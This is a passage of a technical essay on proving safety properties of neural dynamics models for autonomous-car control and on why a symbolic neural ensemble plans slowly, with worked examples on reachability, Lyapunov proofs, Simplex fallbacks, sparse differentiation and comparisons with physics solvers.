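The Lipschitz constant $L$ of a dynamics model limits how fast an error in the state can grow during a plan. With Euler steps of 20 milliseconds, the error grows by a factor of at most $1+0.02L$ per step. If $L$ is 5, an error grows at most 4.2-fold over 15 steps, but if the best proved value is 50, the limit is about 33,000-fold, which is correct but too loose to be useful. Quick methods that multiply the largest possible gain of each layer tend to give such loose values, so much of the proof effort goes into tightening them.

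### Following a set of states through time

A verifier computes the reachable set, the states a car could end up in, by passing a set of starting states through the model step by step. Each step overestimates the set somewhat, and the excess accumulates.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents a tool called DiffReach that does this for both equations and networks. It uses linear bounds for the networks and Taylor models for the equations. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that covers the error. For angles within 0.1 radians, for example, $\sin x$ equals $x$ to within 0.00017. Because the Taylor model keeps the $x$, a term that adds $x$ cancels one that subtracts it, whereas intervals alone would leave a range from −0.2 to 0.2.

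A proof can be hard even when the equations are known. On the standard equations for a quadrotor, immrax, an existing interval-based tool, returned infinitely large sets in up to 95 per cent of trials. DiffReach gave much tighter sets in a similar time. For a dynamics network with three layers of 96 units, DiffReach was about 100 times faster than a method that bounds all ten steps jointly, and its sets were only slightly larger.

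Tighter reachable sets take longer to compute. In one test on a desktop graphics card, the basic method took 2.1 milliseconds. Splitting the starting set into eight parts took 4.8 milliseconds and cut the reachable set's volume by 70 per cent. Gradient-based refinement cut it by 80 per cent but took 108 milliseconds. The first two times would fit within the race car's 20-millisecond control period, so some proofs can run while the car drives, at least on a similar computer.

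Results on larger systems were mixed. DiffReach took 0.2 seconds to compute reachable sets for two seconds of simulated flight by six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables. The sets were on average 1.37 times as wide in position as the spread of 100,000 sampled flights. For a ten-joint arm, they were still about 1.5 times as wide horizontally after 512 splits. Long horizons were harder still. When Shen and Chou tested a quadrotor with a neural controller over horizons up to five times as long as earlier ones, 42 per cent of the trajectories ended in infinitely large sets, and splitting reduced this only to 24 per cent.

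Engineers can also train the network to be easier to verify. Shen and Chou add a penalty for large reachable sets to the training objective, and report much tighter sets with only a slight loss of accuracy. This option doesn't exist for equations derived from Newton's laws. But none of these tests compares a network with the equations it learned from, so they don't show which takes less computation to verify.

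### Proofs without a time limit

Reachable sets cover a few seconds, whereas a car has to stay safe for the whole trip. A Lyapunov function can give such a guarantee, and for a short formula the proof may fit on one line. The sled in the earlier example obeyed $\dot v = -2p - 0.5v$. Its energy is $V = p^2 + v^2/2$, which changes at the rate

$$\dot V = 2pv + v(-2p-0.5v) = -0.5v^2$$

This is never positive, so the energy never rises. If a network replaces the formula, no terms cancel algebraically, so a verifier has to check the inequality over the whole range of states.

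A barrier certificate marks out a set of safe states that the system never leaves. The competition's cersyve benchmark contains neural certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables, and each must hold for every state within the task's limits. Six of the 12 problems had valid certificates, and α,β-CROWN proved each one in one to three seconds.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) reuses proofs from conventional control theory. The method starts from a loose set of control rules already proved safe for unlimited time. A tool turns these rules into a formula that defines which actions are allowed in each state. A verifier then proves that the neural controller picks only allowed actions, so the original safety guarantee also applies to it.

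Adaptive cruise control shows how this works. Suppose a car is 52 metres behind another and closing at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can reduce the closing speed by 5 metres per second every second. It needs $20^2/(2\times5) = 40$ metres to stop closing, so it is safe. Its controller acts every half second. If the car holds its speed, the gap will be 42 metres at the next decision and it will still need 40, so the controller may hold speed. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, the gap will be 41.75 metres and it will need 44.1, so accelerating is forbidden.

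This rule is polynomial because it includes the squared speed, and off-the-shelf verifiers handle only linear rules. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a tool that breaks polynomial problems into linear ones without losing any counterexamples. In a benchmark on vertical collision avoidance, they proved that some scenarios stay safe indefinitely, and they listed every region where the network fails in the unsafe ones.

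They also classify the networks for which a program can always settle such questions, given enough time. These include ReLU networks and networks built from pieces of polynomials. The ensemble's specialists use tanh, a rescaled sigmoid, so they belong to the wider class that contains sigmoid networks, which isn't listed as decidable. The bicycle model has the same difficulty because its tyre formula combines a sine with an arctangent. Solvers for formulas like these usually give answers within a small numerical tolerance. In this respect, an unreadable ReLU network is easier to reason about than a tyre formula familiar to vehicle engineers.

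### Replacing equations to make the proof easier

Some engineers take advantage of this and replace awkward equations with a ReLU network, but only for the proof. This replacement, called a neural abstraction, needs a proved limit on how far the network can differ from the equations.

Take the sine between 0 and $\pi/2$. The one-unit network

$$N(x) = x - \max(0,\,x-1)$$

climbs to 1 and stays there. It is never below the sine and never more than 0.16 above it. If a verifier proves a property for every value between $N(x)-0.16$ and $N(x)$, the property also holds for the sine. More units would narrow the band but add cases to check. Somebody still has to prove the 0.16 with a method that understands sines, but this is a much smaller problem than the original one.

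The competition's hardest stability problems use a similar replacement. A shallow ReLU network replaces the equations of a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, which removes the sines and cosines. A neural controller steers it, and the verifier has to show that a Lyapunov function keeps decreasing. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 problems, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. No other tool produced a proof. The benchmark's description gives no error band, so the 68 proofs apply only to the network that approximates the quadrotor.

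### What carries over to an ensemble

Proving a property for each of the eight specialists doesn't automatically prove it for their blend. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos, 2026), the position paper behind the ensemble's design, works out which guarantees still hold for the blend.

With fixed weights, Lipschitz constants do. If specialist $i$ has the constant $L_i$, the blend's constant satisfies

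$$L_{\text{blend}} \le \sum_i w_i L_i \le \max_i L_i$$

so the blend is never more sensitive than its most sensitive member. The governor's weights stay fixed within a plan, so the bound applies there.

A blend also stays within any output limits that all the specialists share, provided the set of permitted outputs is convex, meaning it contains every point between any two of its points. If every specialist keeps yaw acceleration between −40 and 40, so does every blend. An engineer could therefore run a verifier on one specialist at a time.

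When the safe sets differ, the blend is only guaranteed to stay in their convex hull, which also includes the outputs between them. Suppose one controller passes an obstacle one to three metres to its left, and another passes it one to three metres to its right. Both are safe, but an equal blend may drive straight into the obstacle. Blending across grip levels is safer, but an engineer still has to show that the intermediate outputs are acceptable.

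Weights that depend on the input need an extra term in the bound:

$$L_{\text{blend}} \le \max_i L_i + B L_w$$

Here $B$ is the largest output of any specialist and $L_w$ limits how fast the weights change with the input. Suppose one specialist always predicts 10 and another always predicts −10. Each has a Lipschitz constant of zero, and so does any fixed blend. If the weight shifts entirely from the first to the second while the slip angle rises by 0.1, the prediction falls by 20, which is a slope of −200. $L_w$ is 20, because each of the two weights changes by 1 while the slip angle changes by 0.1, and $B$ is 10, so the bound is 200, equal to the size of the slope.

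The ensemble's weights depend on recent measurements, so its blended prediction can jump from one plan to the next. Smoothing the weights limits the jump. If the governor moves them a tenth of the way towards each new estimate, the change in weights can shift a blend of predictions between −40 and 40 by at most 8 in one control period. This limit doesn't prove that the car stays stable.

Stability needs its own proof even when each model gives a stable controller. Suppose the controller switches completely from one specialist to another, and each has its own Lyapunov function. While a specialist is active, its function shrinks at a rate $\alpha$, and each switch can raise the measured value by a factor of up to $\mu$. A standard result guarantees stability if the average time between switches satisfies

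$$\tau > \frac{\ln \mu}{\alpha}$$

With $\mu = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, this is 1.4 seconds. Switching every two seconds shrinks the value to at most 74 per cent of its previous level each cycle, while switching every second could let it grow by 21 per cent. Both $\mu$ and $\alpha$ have to come from an analysis of the closed loop, not from Lipschitz constants. The result covers only complete switches, and the position paper does not settle whether gradual blending is stable.

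### Proofs about the wrong model

The most serious objection to this approach is that a proof covers the model and not the car. Shen and Chou accept this and state that their guarantees hold for the learned dynamics. The cruise-control example assumes the car in front keeps a constant speed, so its proof doesn't apply when that car brakes.

Equations have the same problem. Suppose the sled's true acceleration differs from the formula by up to 0.05. The best provable statement about its energy is then

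$$\dot V \le -0.5v^2 + 0.05|v|$$

which is negative only when the sled moves faster than 0.1. At lower speeds the energy might rise. The proof degrades in the same way whether the error comes from a network or from a missing term in a formula.

The objection is therefore a demand for an error bound, which has to come from data. Shen and Chou suggest conformal prediction, which uses the errors on held-out measurements to set a margin that covers, say, 95 per cent of errors on new ones. This works if the new measurements resemble the old. A change of regime can break that assumption, as Spotorno and colleagues point out in the position paper, and a sudden wet patch is such a change. Mathematical proof can't guarantee that the margin will still hold then, so engineers who take this position rely on run-time checks for those cases.

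### Monitor and fallback

The usual arrangement for such checks is called Simplex. A high-performance controller drives most of the time. A decision module monitors it and can hand control to a simpler controller that engineers trust more, such as one that brakes in a straight line. The high-performance controller can be an MPC with any dynamics model, compiled or symbolic.

The decision module can reuse the formula for allowed actions. Proving in advance that an MPC's commands always satisfy such a formula would be hard, because they are computed by optimisation, but checking a single command takes only a few arithmetic operations. If the planner outputs an acceleration command for the car at 52 metres, the module rejects it and brakes.

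That car needs 40 metres to stop and has 52, so it uses up its 12-metre margin in 0.6 seconds. Detecting the problem, deciding to switch and applying the brakes all have to fit into that time. Waiting for the symbolic ensemble's half-second plan would use up ten of the 12 metres, so the monitor has to run on its own schedule.

A monitor can also look for signs that no specialist fits the road. The position paper proposes to combine the size of the prediction error, the spread of the governor's weights and how long the mismatch lasts. A single large error could equally come from a faulty sensor. To set the alarm threshold, the paper suggests fitting a curve to the largest errors in normal driving. Above a high level $u$, the share of errors that also exceed a threshold $\tau$ is roughly

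$$\left(1+\xi\,\frac{\tau-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where $\xi$ and $\sigma$ come from the fit. Suppose 1 per cent of readings exceed $u$, $\sigma$ is 1 and the threshold is 15 above $u$. If $\xi$ is 0.1, a monitor that checks 50 times a second gives a false alarm about every five hours. If $\xi$ is really 0.2, it gives one every 34 minutes. Small errors in the fit therefore matter a lot, and the paper treats the threshold as an operating point to test on new data, with no guaranteed false-alarm rate.

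Simplex works with any high-performance controller, which weakens the case for readable or modular models. Spotorno and colleagues concede that one fixed network with a good monitor and fallback may be preferable, and that the specialists would have to justify their use through earlier detection, easier revalidation or fewer interruptions. But Simplex also has weaknesses. For example, if the monitor and the planner share a yaw-rate sensor, one fault can cause errors in both.

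The fallback also depends on a model. The 40-metre stopping distance assumes dry-road braking. If rain halves the braking, the car needs 80 metres, and the fallback fails on wet roads, where the car is most likely to need it. An engineer can always assume wet-road braking, but then the car may approach at no more than about 16 metres per second from 52 metres away, even on dry asphalt.

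## Does transparency itself cause the slowdown?

The symbolic ensemble takes half a second to plan, which is too long for a safety monitor or a car, so the cause of the delay matters. Spotorno and colleagues describe the slowdown of 72 to 102 times as a "fixed structural tax", but their two controllers differed both in the model and in how the computer ran it. The slowdown could come from keeping the model open to audit, from the size of the networks, or from the particular way CasADi stored them.

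The study describes its design in enough detail to count operations, and the counts suggest that model size causes most of the slowdown. They also suggest that a symbolic graph of the bicycle model would run nearly as fast as the compiled version.

### Counting the arithmetic

The paper gives no operation count and doesn't list the networks' inputs. In the bicycle model, the accelerations depend only on the three velocities and the two commands, so suppose that each specialist takes those five numbers and returns three accelerations. With three hidden layers of 64 units, one specialist needs

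$$5\times 64 + 64\times 64 + 64\times 64 + 64\times 3 = 8{,}704$$

multiplications. Eight specialists need 69,632, and a 15-step plan needs just over a million. Each multiplication comes with an addition, and each hidden unit applies one tanh. One call to the ensemble therefore takes about 141,000 operations, and one pass over the plan takes 2.1 million.

The bicycle model computes the same three accelerations in about 44 operations, counting a sine or an arctangent as one. The slip angles take 9, the tyre forces 10, the drive force 7 and Newton's laws 18. The exact number depends on how an engineer writes the equations, but the ensemble does roughly 3,000 times as much arithmetic.

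A slowdown of 72 to 102 times is small by comparison, probably because the physics controller spends very little of its time evaluating the physics model. IPOPT also assembles and solves a large system of linear equations in every round, tests its steps and checks for convergence. For the ensemble, the linear algebra alone took about 9 milliseconds, longer than an entire solve with the physics model.

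The ratio therefore depends heavily on the solver. If a leaner solver saved 3.5 milliseconds per plan with either model, the F1TENTH physics solve would drop from about 7.4 milliseconds to 3.9, while the ensemble would still take over half a second. The ratio would nearly double even though the ensemble's transparency had not changed.

### What the derivatives add

The solver also needs first derivatives, and with IPOPT's exact method it needs second derivatives too. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, explains a classic result that limits how much work these take for a function with $n$ inputs and one output. Reverse-mode automatic differentiation computes the whole gradient with a fixed multiple of the work needed for one evaluation, however large $n$ is. It runs the program once and then applies the chain rule backwards from the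 output.

*On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (2022) shows where the multiple comes from. It is at most the worst ratio for any single operation in the program. For a product of two variables, the backward pass adds one multiplication and one addition per input. If each of these counts as one operation, the ratio is

$$\frac{1 + 2\times(1+1)}{1} = 5$$

A trained network does better than this limit because its weights are constants. The backward pass uses each weight once more, so computing a value and its gradient takes about as much work as two evaluations.

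A Jacobian needs one backward pass per output or one forward pass per input. *Hessian-informed, Coordinate Friendly Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in Linear Time* (2026) describes the usual route to the Hessian, which is to compute a gradient in reverse mode and then differentiate that computation once per input. For one specialist with five inputs and three outputs, this gives:

| What the solver needs | How the software gets it | Work, in evaluations |
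|---|---|---|
| Accelerations | One forward pass | 1 |
| Jacobian | Three backward passes | 3 |
| Hessian of a weighted sum of the outputs | One backward pass, then five passes of double length | 11 |

Each solver iteration therefore needs about 15 evaluations' worth of arithmetic at each of the 15 planning points, or about 32 million operations in total. The paper doesn't report how many iterations IPOPT took. If it took ten, the profiled 588 milliseconds of evaluation time is 1.9 nanoseconds per operation, which is plausible for a program that interprets a graph one operation at a time. The amount of arithmetic alone could therefore account for the evaluation time.

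Similar multiples apply to the bicycle model, which needs about 10,000 operations per round. At the same 1.9 nanoseconds per operation, ten rounds would take about 0.2 milliseconds. Sines and arctangents take longer than multiplications, but even if the rounds took five times as long, the total would be about a millisecond.

### How software skips the zeros

Spotorno and colleagues instead attribute the slowdown to a "cost to compute zeros", the computation spent running dense networks to fill a matrix whose entries are mostly zero. Testing this explanation requires examining how software handles those zeros.

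Sparse automatic differentiation first works out which entries of the Jacobian can be nonzero. *Sparser, Better, Faster, Stronger* (Hill and Dalle, 2025) describes a method that attaches to every number in the calculation a list of the inputs it depends on. A sum or a product gets the combined lists of its two parts. A sine keeps the list of its argument, and a rounding function drops it because the function's slope is zero almost everywhere.

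In the bicycle model, the front tyre's side force depends on the three velocities and the steering angle. The motor command enters only through the drive force, which doesn't appear in the equation for sideways acceleration. The software can therefore treat the effect of the motor command on sideways acceleration as always zero. In a dense network, by contrast, every unit in the first layer mixes all five inputs, so the software lists every output as depending on all five.

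The method is conservative because a missed input could corrupt the derivatives, while an extra one only wastes time. For example, it would list $x$ as an input of $x - x$, although the result is always zero.

Next, the software groups the columns, a step called matrix colouring. Take a plan of three steps for a system with one state and no inputs. Each row below belongs to an equation $x_{k+1} - F(x_k) = 0$, and each column belongs to one of the states $x_0$ to $x_3$:

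$$J=\begin{bmatrix} a & 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & b & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & c & 1\end{bmatrix}$$

A forward pass multiplies $J$ by a chosen vector. Recovering the columns one at a time takes four passes. But the first and third columns never have a non-zero entry in the same row, and neither do the second and fourth, so the software can give each pair one colour and recover it in a single pass:

$$J\begin{bmatrix}1\\0\\1\\0\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}a\\1\\c\end{bmatrix},\qquad J\begin{bmatrix}0\\1\\0\\1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}1\\b\\1\end{bmatrix}$$

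The software already has the pattern, so it can assign $a$ to the first column and $c$ to the third. A plan of 100 steps would still need only two passes.

The same method works for the race car. Each of the six states can alternate between two colours at successive steps, and each command can keep one colour throughout, so 14 passes are enough for all 126 columns. In Hill and Dalle's tests on a simulated chemical reaction, the number of colours needed rose from 9 for the smallest version, with 72 inputs, to 10 for the largest, with 73,728. Using the pattern made computing the Jacobian over a thousand times faster on large versions.

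*Revisiting Sparse Matrix Coloring and Bicoloring* (Montoison, Dalle and Gebremedhin, 2025) explains that finding the smallest number of colours is NP-hard, so tools use quick rules that usually come close. A single row or column with many nonzero entries can increase the number of colours needed. In optimal control this happens when the solver also has to choose a physical parameter that appears in every step. If IPOPT had to choose the governor's eight weights as well as the commands, each weight would add a column with 45 entries, one for every acceleration equation in the plan. In such cases, Montoison and colleagues recover the dense columns with forward passes and the remaining rows with backward passes. The symbolic ensemble avoids the problem by fixing the weights before each solve.

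CasADi does all this when it builds the Jacobian, before the first plan. Andersson and colleagues write that finding the sparsity pattern is often the step that takes the most computation. To speed it up, CasADi divides the matrix into coarse blocks and then refines only those that contain non-zero entries. For a matrix with 100,000 rows and columns and three non-zero diagonals, this takes 7 sweeps instead of 1,563. The solver evaluates the resulting expression, which contains no permanent zeros, while the car drives.

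### What the 3.6 per cent density measures

The phrase "cost to compute zeros" is mostly wrong. At each planning step, the software computes 15 derivatives through the networks, one for each combination of three accelerations and five inputs. The solver needs 13 of them. The other two, the effects of the motor command on sideways and yaw acceleration, are exactly zero in the bicycle model. The networks have to learn that these are close to zero, but computing them adds almost no work because a single backward pass gives the derivatives with respect to all five inputs at once.

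The density itself follows from the layout of the plan. Under the five-input assumption, the two position equations have 5 non-zero entries each, the heading equation has 3, and the three acceleration equations have 6 each. That makes 31 per step. With six more for the starting state, the 96 equations in 126 unknowns have

$$\frac{15\times 31 + 6}{96\times 126} = \frac{471}{12{,}096} \approx 3.9\%$$

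The controller also limits how fast the steering angle may change. If this limit is written as 14 extra rows with two entries each, the total is 499 entries out of 13,860, or 3.6 per cent, which matches the published figure. The paper doesn't list its rows, so the match could be partly coincidence. But if the networks had also taken position and heading as inputs, the same count would have given 4.6 per cent.

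This calculation doesn't involve the hidden layers, so a specialist with one hidden unit would give the same 3.6 per cent as one with a million. Doubling the plan to 30 steps would lower the density to 1.9 per cent without changing any weights. Replacing the networks with the physics model would give a density of 3.4 per cent, and IPOPT solves that problem in a few milliseconds. The density could hardly have differed between the two cars, since both have the same six states, two commands and 15 steps, although Spotorno and colleagues consider the match significant.

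The density therefore can't show how far engineers could prune the networks, although the paper concludes from it that pruning might shrink the graph tenfold. Sparsity detection can't show this either, because it counts a connection with a weight of 0.000001 as a dependency even if removing it would make no measurable difference.

A better argument for pruning is that the specialists seem far too large for the job. Eight networks with about 70,000 weights imitate variations of a formula that takes 44 operations. To find out how many of those weights are unnecessary, someone has to remove units and measure how well the car still drives.

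### Two ways to store a network

CasADi offers two kinds of symbolic graph, SX and MX. The study used only SX, which stores scalar operations, whereas MX stores operations on whole matrices. CasADi's user guide compares them on $3x+y$, where $x$ is a two-by-two matrix and $y$ is a single number. The SX graph has eight operations, a multiplication and an addition for each entry, and the MX graph has two.

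The difference is much bigger for a specialist. CasADi's matrix graph has one operation that multiplies two matrices and adds a third, so each hidden layer takes that operation and a tanh. A specialist takes 7 operations and the whole ensemble about 70, compared with 141,000 in the scalar graph. CasADi's matrix operations were chosen so that their derivatives can be written with the same set, so an auditor could still trace every derivative to a specialist. The auditor might prefer the matrix graph, because it reads as a list of layers.

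Spotorno and colleagues used SX, the scalar type that the developers recommend for speed, which suggests that the scalar graph did not cause the half second. In the project wiki's *FAQ*, jgillis (2021) describes SX as optimised for speed and MX for memory use, and recommends SX until the user runs out of memory or needs an operation that SX doesn't support. According to the user guide, SX also has much less overhead per operation.

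That advice suits short formulas such as the bicycle model, where each operation handles one number. In a specialist, one matrix operation does 4,096 multiplications, so its overhead hardly matters. The guide also says matrix graphs can be more efficient for this kind of calculation. With a small change to their code, the authors could have measured whether the matrix graph would be faster for eight specialists.

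Engineers can also build a mixed graph by wrapping each specialist in a function made of scalar operations and having a matrix graph call it at each step. CasADi would then store each specialist once instead of 15 times. The number of multiplications would stay the same, but the smaller graph would take less memory, and fetching data from memory can take longer than the arithmetic.

### The missing comparison

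Separating the effect of the model from the effect of interpretation takes four measurements, and the study reports two of them:

| | Interpreted graph | Compiled code |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle model | Not reported | 4.7–7.6 ms |
| Eight specialists | 518–572 ms | Not reported |

Timing the interpreted bicycle model would show how much transparency slows a small model. Based on the operation counts above, it should take at most about a millisecond longer than the compiled version. If so, a manufacturer that plans with equations could leave every derivative traceable at run time and lose almost no speed. A result of 100 milliseconds would mean that interpretation has a large fixed overhead, and would make the authors' account look much stronger.

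Timing the compiled ensemble would show how much of the slowdown comes from interpretation. If it took 500 milliseconds, the networks' size would account for nearly all of the slowdown, and leaving the graph open would add very little time. If it took 7 milliseconds, interpretation would account for nearly all of it, and the authors would be right to attribute the difference to auditability. At 50 milliseconds, interpretation would account for a factor of about 11 and the networks' size for a factor of about 7.

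The answer would also depend on what "compiled" means. In the quadrotor tests by Salzmann and colleagues, both versions of the largest network ran as machine code, but the one built from CasADi's own operations was 56 times slower than the batched one. A fair test therefore needs a third column for networks evaluated as batches of matrices.

Research on other optimisation problems also suggests that the form in which the solver receives the network greatly affects its speed. In *Nonlinear Optimization with GPU-Accelerated Neural Network Constraints*, Parker, Dowson and colleagues (2025) solved the same problems with the network in two forms. In the first, the solver treats every hidden unit as an extra unknown with its own equation. In the second, it receives only the network's outputs and derivatives, computed on a GPU. The second form was faster and took fewer iterations on both a digit-image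 task and a power-grid problem.

The first form goes well beyond a symbolic graph. For the ensemble, it would add 23,040 unknowns to the plan, one for each hidden unit at each step, while IPOPT currently solves for only the 126 states and commands. *Formulations and scalability of neural network surrogates in nonlinear optimization problems* (2024) also covers an intermediate form, the closest match to the ensemble, in which the solver's modelling software holds the network as one long nested expression. The paper suggests speeding this up by letting the software treat a layer as one vector-valued function and reuse repeated sub-expressions. Neither change would hide anything from an auditor. Hiding the internals made it possible to include networks with hundreds of millions of parameters with modest extra computation. A solver can't use a hidden network to prove that a solution is the best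 possible, but IPOPT doesn't attempt such proofs, so the ensemble would lose nothing there.

The way code runs on the hardware can also produce a gap as large as the one in the study. In *CUDAMPC*, Akbari and Greeff (2026) ran the same planning algorithm and aircraft model in two ways on the same GPU. The PyTorch version sends the GPU a long series of small jobs, while their own version runs the whole optimisation loop as a single job. Their version was 136 times faster for 5-step plans and up to 965 times faster for 50-step plans. For 1,000 steps, it cut the number of jobs from 172,456 to 1 and memory traffic from 17.4 gigabytes to 31 megabytes. Neither version was meaningfully easier to audit, so a hundredfold gap between two controllers is weak evidence about the effect of transparency.

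### Getting down to 20 milliseconds

Tenfold pruning would cut evaluation time, which is 96 per cent of the solve time, from about 514 milliseconds to 51. The other 21 milliseconds would not change, so a plan would take about 73 milliseconds, nearly four control periods.

The best-known research on simplifying networks for control pursued a different goal. *Model-Based Control with Sparse Neural Dynamics* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gradually replaces units in ReLU networks with either zero, which deletes the unit, or the identity, which passes its input through unchanged. During training, each unit is a weighted mixture of ReLU, zero and identity, and the method shifts the weights until only one option remains. It also gradually lowers the limit on how many ReLUs the network may keep.

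The method removes ReLUs from the network so that a mixed-integer solver has fewer decisions to make. The solver finds the best possible plan by deciding whether each ReLU is on or off. On two test functions made of four flat pieces, the method recovered the exact pieces with only two ReLUs left. On robot tasks such as pushing objects and handling a rope, prediction accuracy fell only slightly, and the controllers outperformed existing methods.

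This is encouraging evidence that dynamics networks contain a lot of unnecessary nonlinearity. But a unit that becomes an identity still needs its multiplications, so the number of ReLUs is a poor guide to how long the symbolic ensemble would take to run. The specialists also use tanh, which has no on and off states. Pruning for speed would have to remove connections. This suits a scalar graph, where deleting any connection removes a multiplication and an addition, whereas batched matrix code usually gets faster only when whole units are removed.

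Training smaller networks from the start may be simpler. With 16 units per layer instead of 64, a specialist needs 640 multiplications instead of 8,704. There is less room to reduce the number of specialists, because a weighted average needs at least five to independently vary the bicycle model's four combinations of friction, mass and drag. Even eight didn't fully cover the compound change.

Dropping the second derivatives could help almost as much as pruning, and it would leave every entry of the Jacobian traceable. The controller minimizes a sum of squared position errors and squared command changes. The networks don't appear directly in this objective, so the Gauss–Newton approximation doesn't need their second derivatives. The work per round would fall from about 15 evaluations to 4, though the solver might need more rounds, which would offset some of the saving.

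| Change | Reduction in arithmetic per round |
|---|---|
| Five specialists instead of eight | 1.6 times |
| 16 units per layer instead of 64 | 13.6 times |
| No second derivatives of the networks | 3.75 times |
| All three | 82 times |

With all three changes and the same number of rounds, evaluation would take about 6 milliseconds, even with an interpreted graph. If everything else took as long as a whole solve with the physics model, a plan would be ready in 11 to 14 milliseconds on a desktop computer. If everything else still took 21 milliseconds, the controller would miss its deadline even if evaluating the networks took no time. Accuracy is more uncertain, because nobody has shown that networks with 16 units per layer can predict a skid well enough, and the full-size specialists already gained less from adaptation than the exact equations did.

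A GPU solver would save the ensemble little time. It would speed up the linear algebra, which takes 9 of the profiled 612 milliseconds, so the saving would be at most 1.5 per cent. GPU solvers also do best on long plans, and the ensemble plans only 15 steps. For a pendulum, Akbari and Greeff's solver was 1.9 times as fast as the next-fastest one with 50 steps and 20 times as fast with 1,000, while ordinary processors remained competitive on short plans. Their six robot benchmarks use ordinary equations, so they don't show how the solver would perform with neural dynamics.

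An investigator who replays a run of this solver might also be unable to reproduce the original plan exactly. The solver splits the plan among groups of processor threads that don't always wait for each other, so a group may use a neighbour's result from the previous iteration. Akbari and Greeff cite a proof that such schemes still converge, but if the timing differs between two runs, the results could too.

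Spotorno and colleagues propose an asynchronous design in which the governor doesn't wait for the solver. This design would suit a solve that takes 73 milliseconds after tenfold pruning better than one that takes half a second. The 73-millisecond plan would arrive four periods late with 11 of its 15 steps still usable, as long as the controller planned from where it expected the car to be when the plan arrived. The Lexus controller of Dallas and colleagues already plans from a predicted position in this way, with a 50-millisecond delay.

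The design needn't make auditing much harder if the solver keeps one fixed copy of the weights for each plan and logs it with the result. An auditor could then trace every derivative as before. The car would still sometimes follow a plan made with dry-road weights for up to two solves, or about 150 milliseconds, after the governor detected a wet road.

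## How the choice of physics model changes the result

The symbolic ensemble looks slow partly because the bicycle model it replaces is a short formula. Each specialist does about 400 times as much arithmetic as that formula. On KSTAR, a South Korean tokamak (a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields for fusion research), a network of almost the same size runs 200 to 400 times faster than the physics model it replaces.

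KSTAR heats its plasma with microwave beams, and the controller has to predict where each beam will deposit its energy. A physics code called TORBEAM traces the beam through the plasma, but even a simplified real-time version takes 10 to 20 milliseconds. Rothstein, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *TorbeamNN*, trained a network on the full version that makes the prediction in about 0.05 milliseconds. In an experiment, its predictions differed from the full version's by 0.28 centimetres on average once the plasma had settled. Although the network is hundreds of times faster than the real-time version, removing a 20-millisecond calculation only roughly halves the total delay, because the mirror that aims the beam takes about 20 milliseconds to start moving.

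### How large a network can be before it is slower

Suppose the physics needs $S$ steps to make a prediction and each step takes a time $t$. If a network takes a time $\tau$ per weight, the two are equally fast when the number of weights is

$$W = \frac{S\,t}{\tau}$$

The bicycle model takes 44 operations. At two operations per weight, a neural network with the same operation count has 22 weights. With five inputs and three outputs, that is enough for only two hidden units, which could hardly reproduce a skid.

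A power grid gives a very different answer. Mulle, Kang and Gong (2026), in *HiPreNets*, use a model of the New England grid with ten generators and 20 state variables. Their solver applies Euler's rule in steps of a millisecond, so predicting five seconds ahead takes 5,000 steps and 294.87 milliseconds, or 59 microseconds per step. They trained one network to jump straight to the state five seconds later and a second to correct the first one's errors. Together the networks have about 261,000 weights and take 1.24 milliseconds, or 4.75 nanoseconds per weight. The break-even size is therefore

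$$W = \frac{5{,}000\times 59\ \mu\text{s}}{4.75\ \text{ns}} \approx 62\text{ million}$$

The actual pair is 238 times smaller than this, and so 238 times faster than the solver.

The networks' speed advantage comes from skipping the intermediate steps. For a single step, the break-even size is 12,400 weights, and the pair would be 21 times slower than Euler's rule. A controller that needs the state every 20 milliseconds, like the race car's, would gain nothing from networks of this size, because 20 Euler steps take 1.18 milliseconds. Smaller networks might be enough for such short jumps. The current networks also have no control inputs, so a controller couldn't use them to compare plans.

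For a 20-second prediction, the networks took 11.01 milliseconds and the solver took 1,034, which reduces the networks' speed advantage to 94 times. Mulle and colleagues attribute the drop to having to run the networks four times in a row. But the solver also has four times as many steps to compute, so this alone should leave the ratio unchanged. The networks took almost nine times as long as they did for a five-second prediction, while the solver took only 3.5 times as long. Extra work between the network calls may explain part of this difference, but the paper doesn't break the times down.

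The solver could also be much faster. One Euler step for the grid takes roughly 850 operations, so the measured time is about 70 nanoseconds per operation. At 2 nanoseconds, close to the estimate for the symbolic ensemble's interpreter, the solver would need 8.5 milliseconds and the networks would be only seven times faster. This is somewhat optimistic because sines take longer than 2 nanoseconds.

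Euler's method is a poor choice here too. For an undamped oscillation of one cycle per second, Euler steps of one millisecond increase the amplitude by 10 per cent over five seconds. Runge–Kutta steps of 20 milliseconds keep the error below 0.01 per cent with a fifth as many model evaluations. The networks could also run faster, since they take only 0.14 milliseconds per prediction in batches of 100.

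Slow baselines are common in this kind of research. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) examines 76 articles that report beating a standard solver on equations related to fluid flow, and finds that 60 used a weak baseline. Some compared a network with a solver set to a much higher accuracy. *Differentiable Programming for Computational Plasma Physics* (2024) estimates that standard methods are faster in most instances. When a network is reported to be "hundreds of times faster", the speedup may therefore be due as much to slow code in the baseline as to the difficulty of the physics.

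### Heating steel with a laser

The network's advantage is more secure in a laser-processing study from July 2026. Halilovic, Zhang and Tartakovsky (2026), in *Model predictive control for laser thermal processing*, simulate a laser that follows a fixed path over a steel plate. The controller adjusts the laser's power to keep the hottest point on the surface between 760 and 800 kelvin. The temperature $T$ obeys the heat equation

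$$\rho\,c\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial t} = \nabla\cdot(k\,\nabla T)$$

where the conductivity $k$ sets how fast heat spreads, and the density $\rho$ and heat capacity $c$ set how much the steel warms. All three vary with temperature, so the solver has to find the temperatures at about 320,000 grid points by repeated correction. It takes 103 milliseconds to simulate 0.125 milliseconds, which is one control interval.

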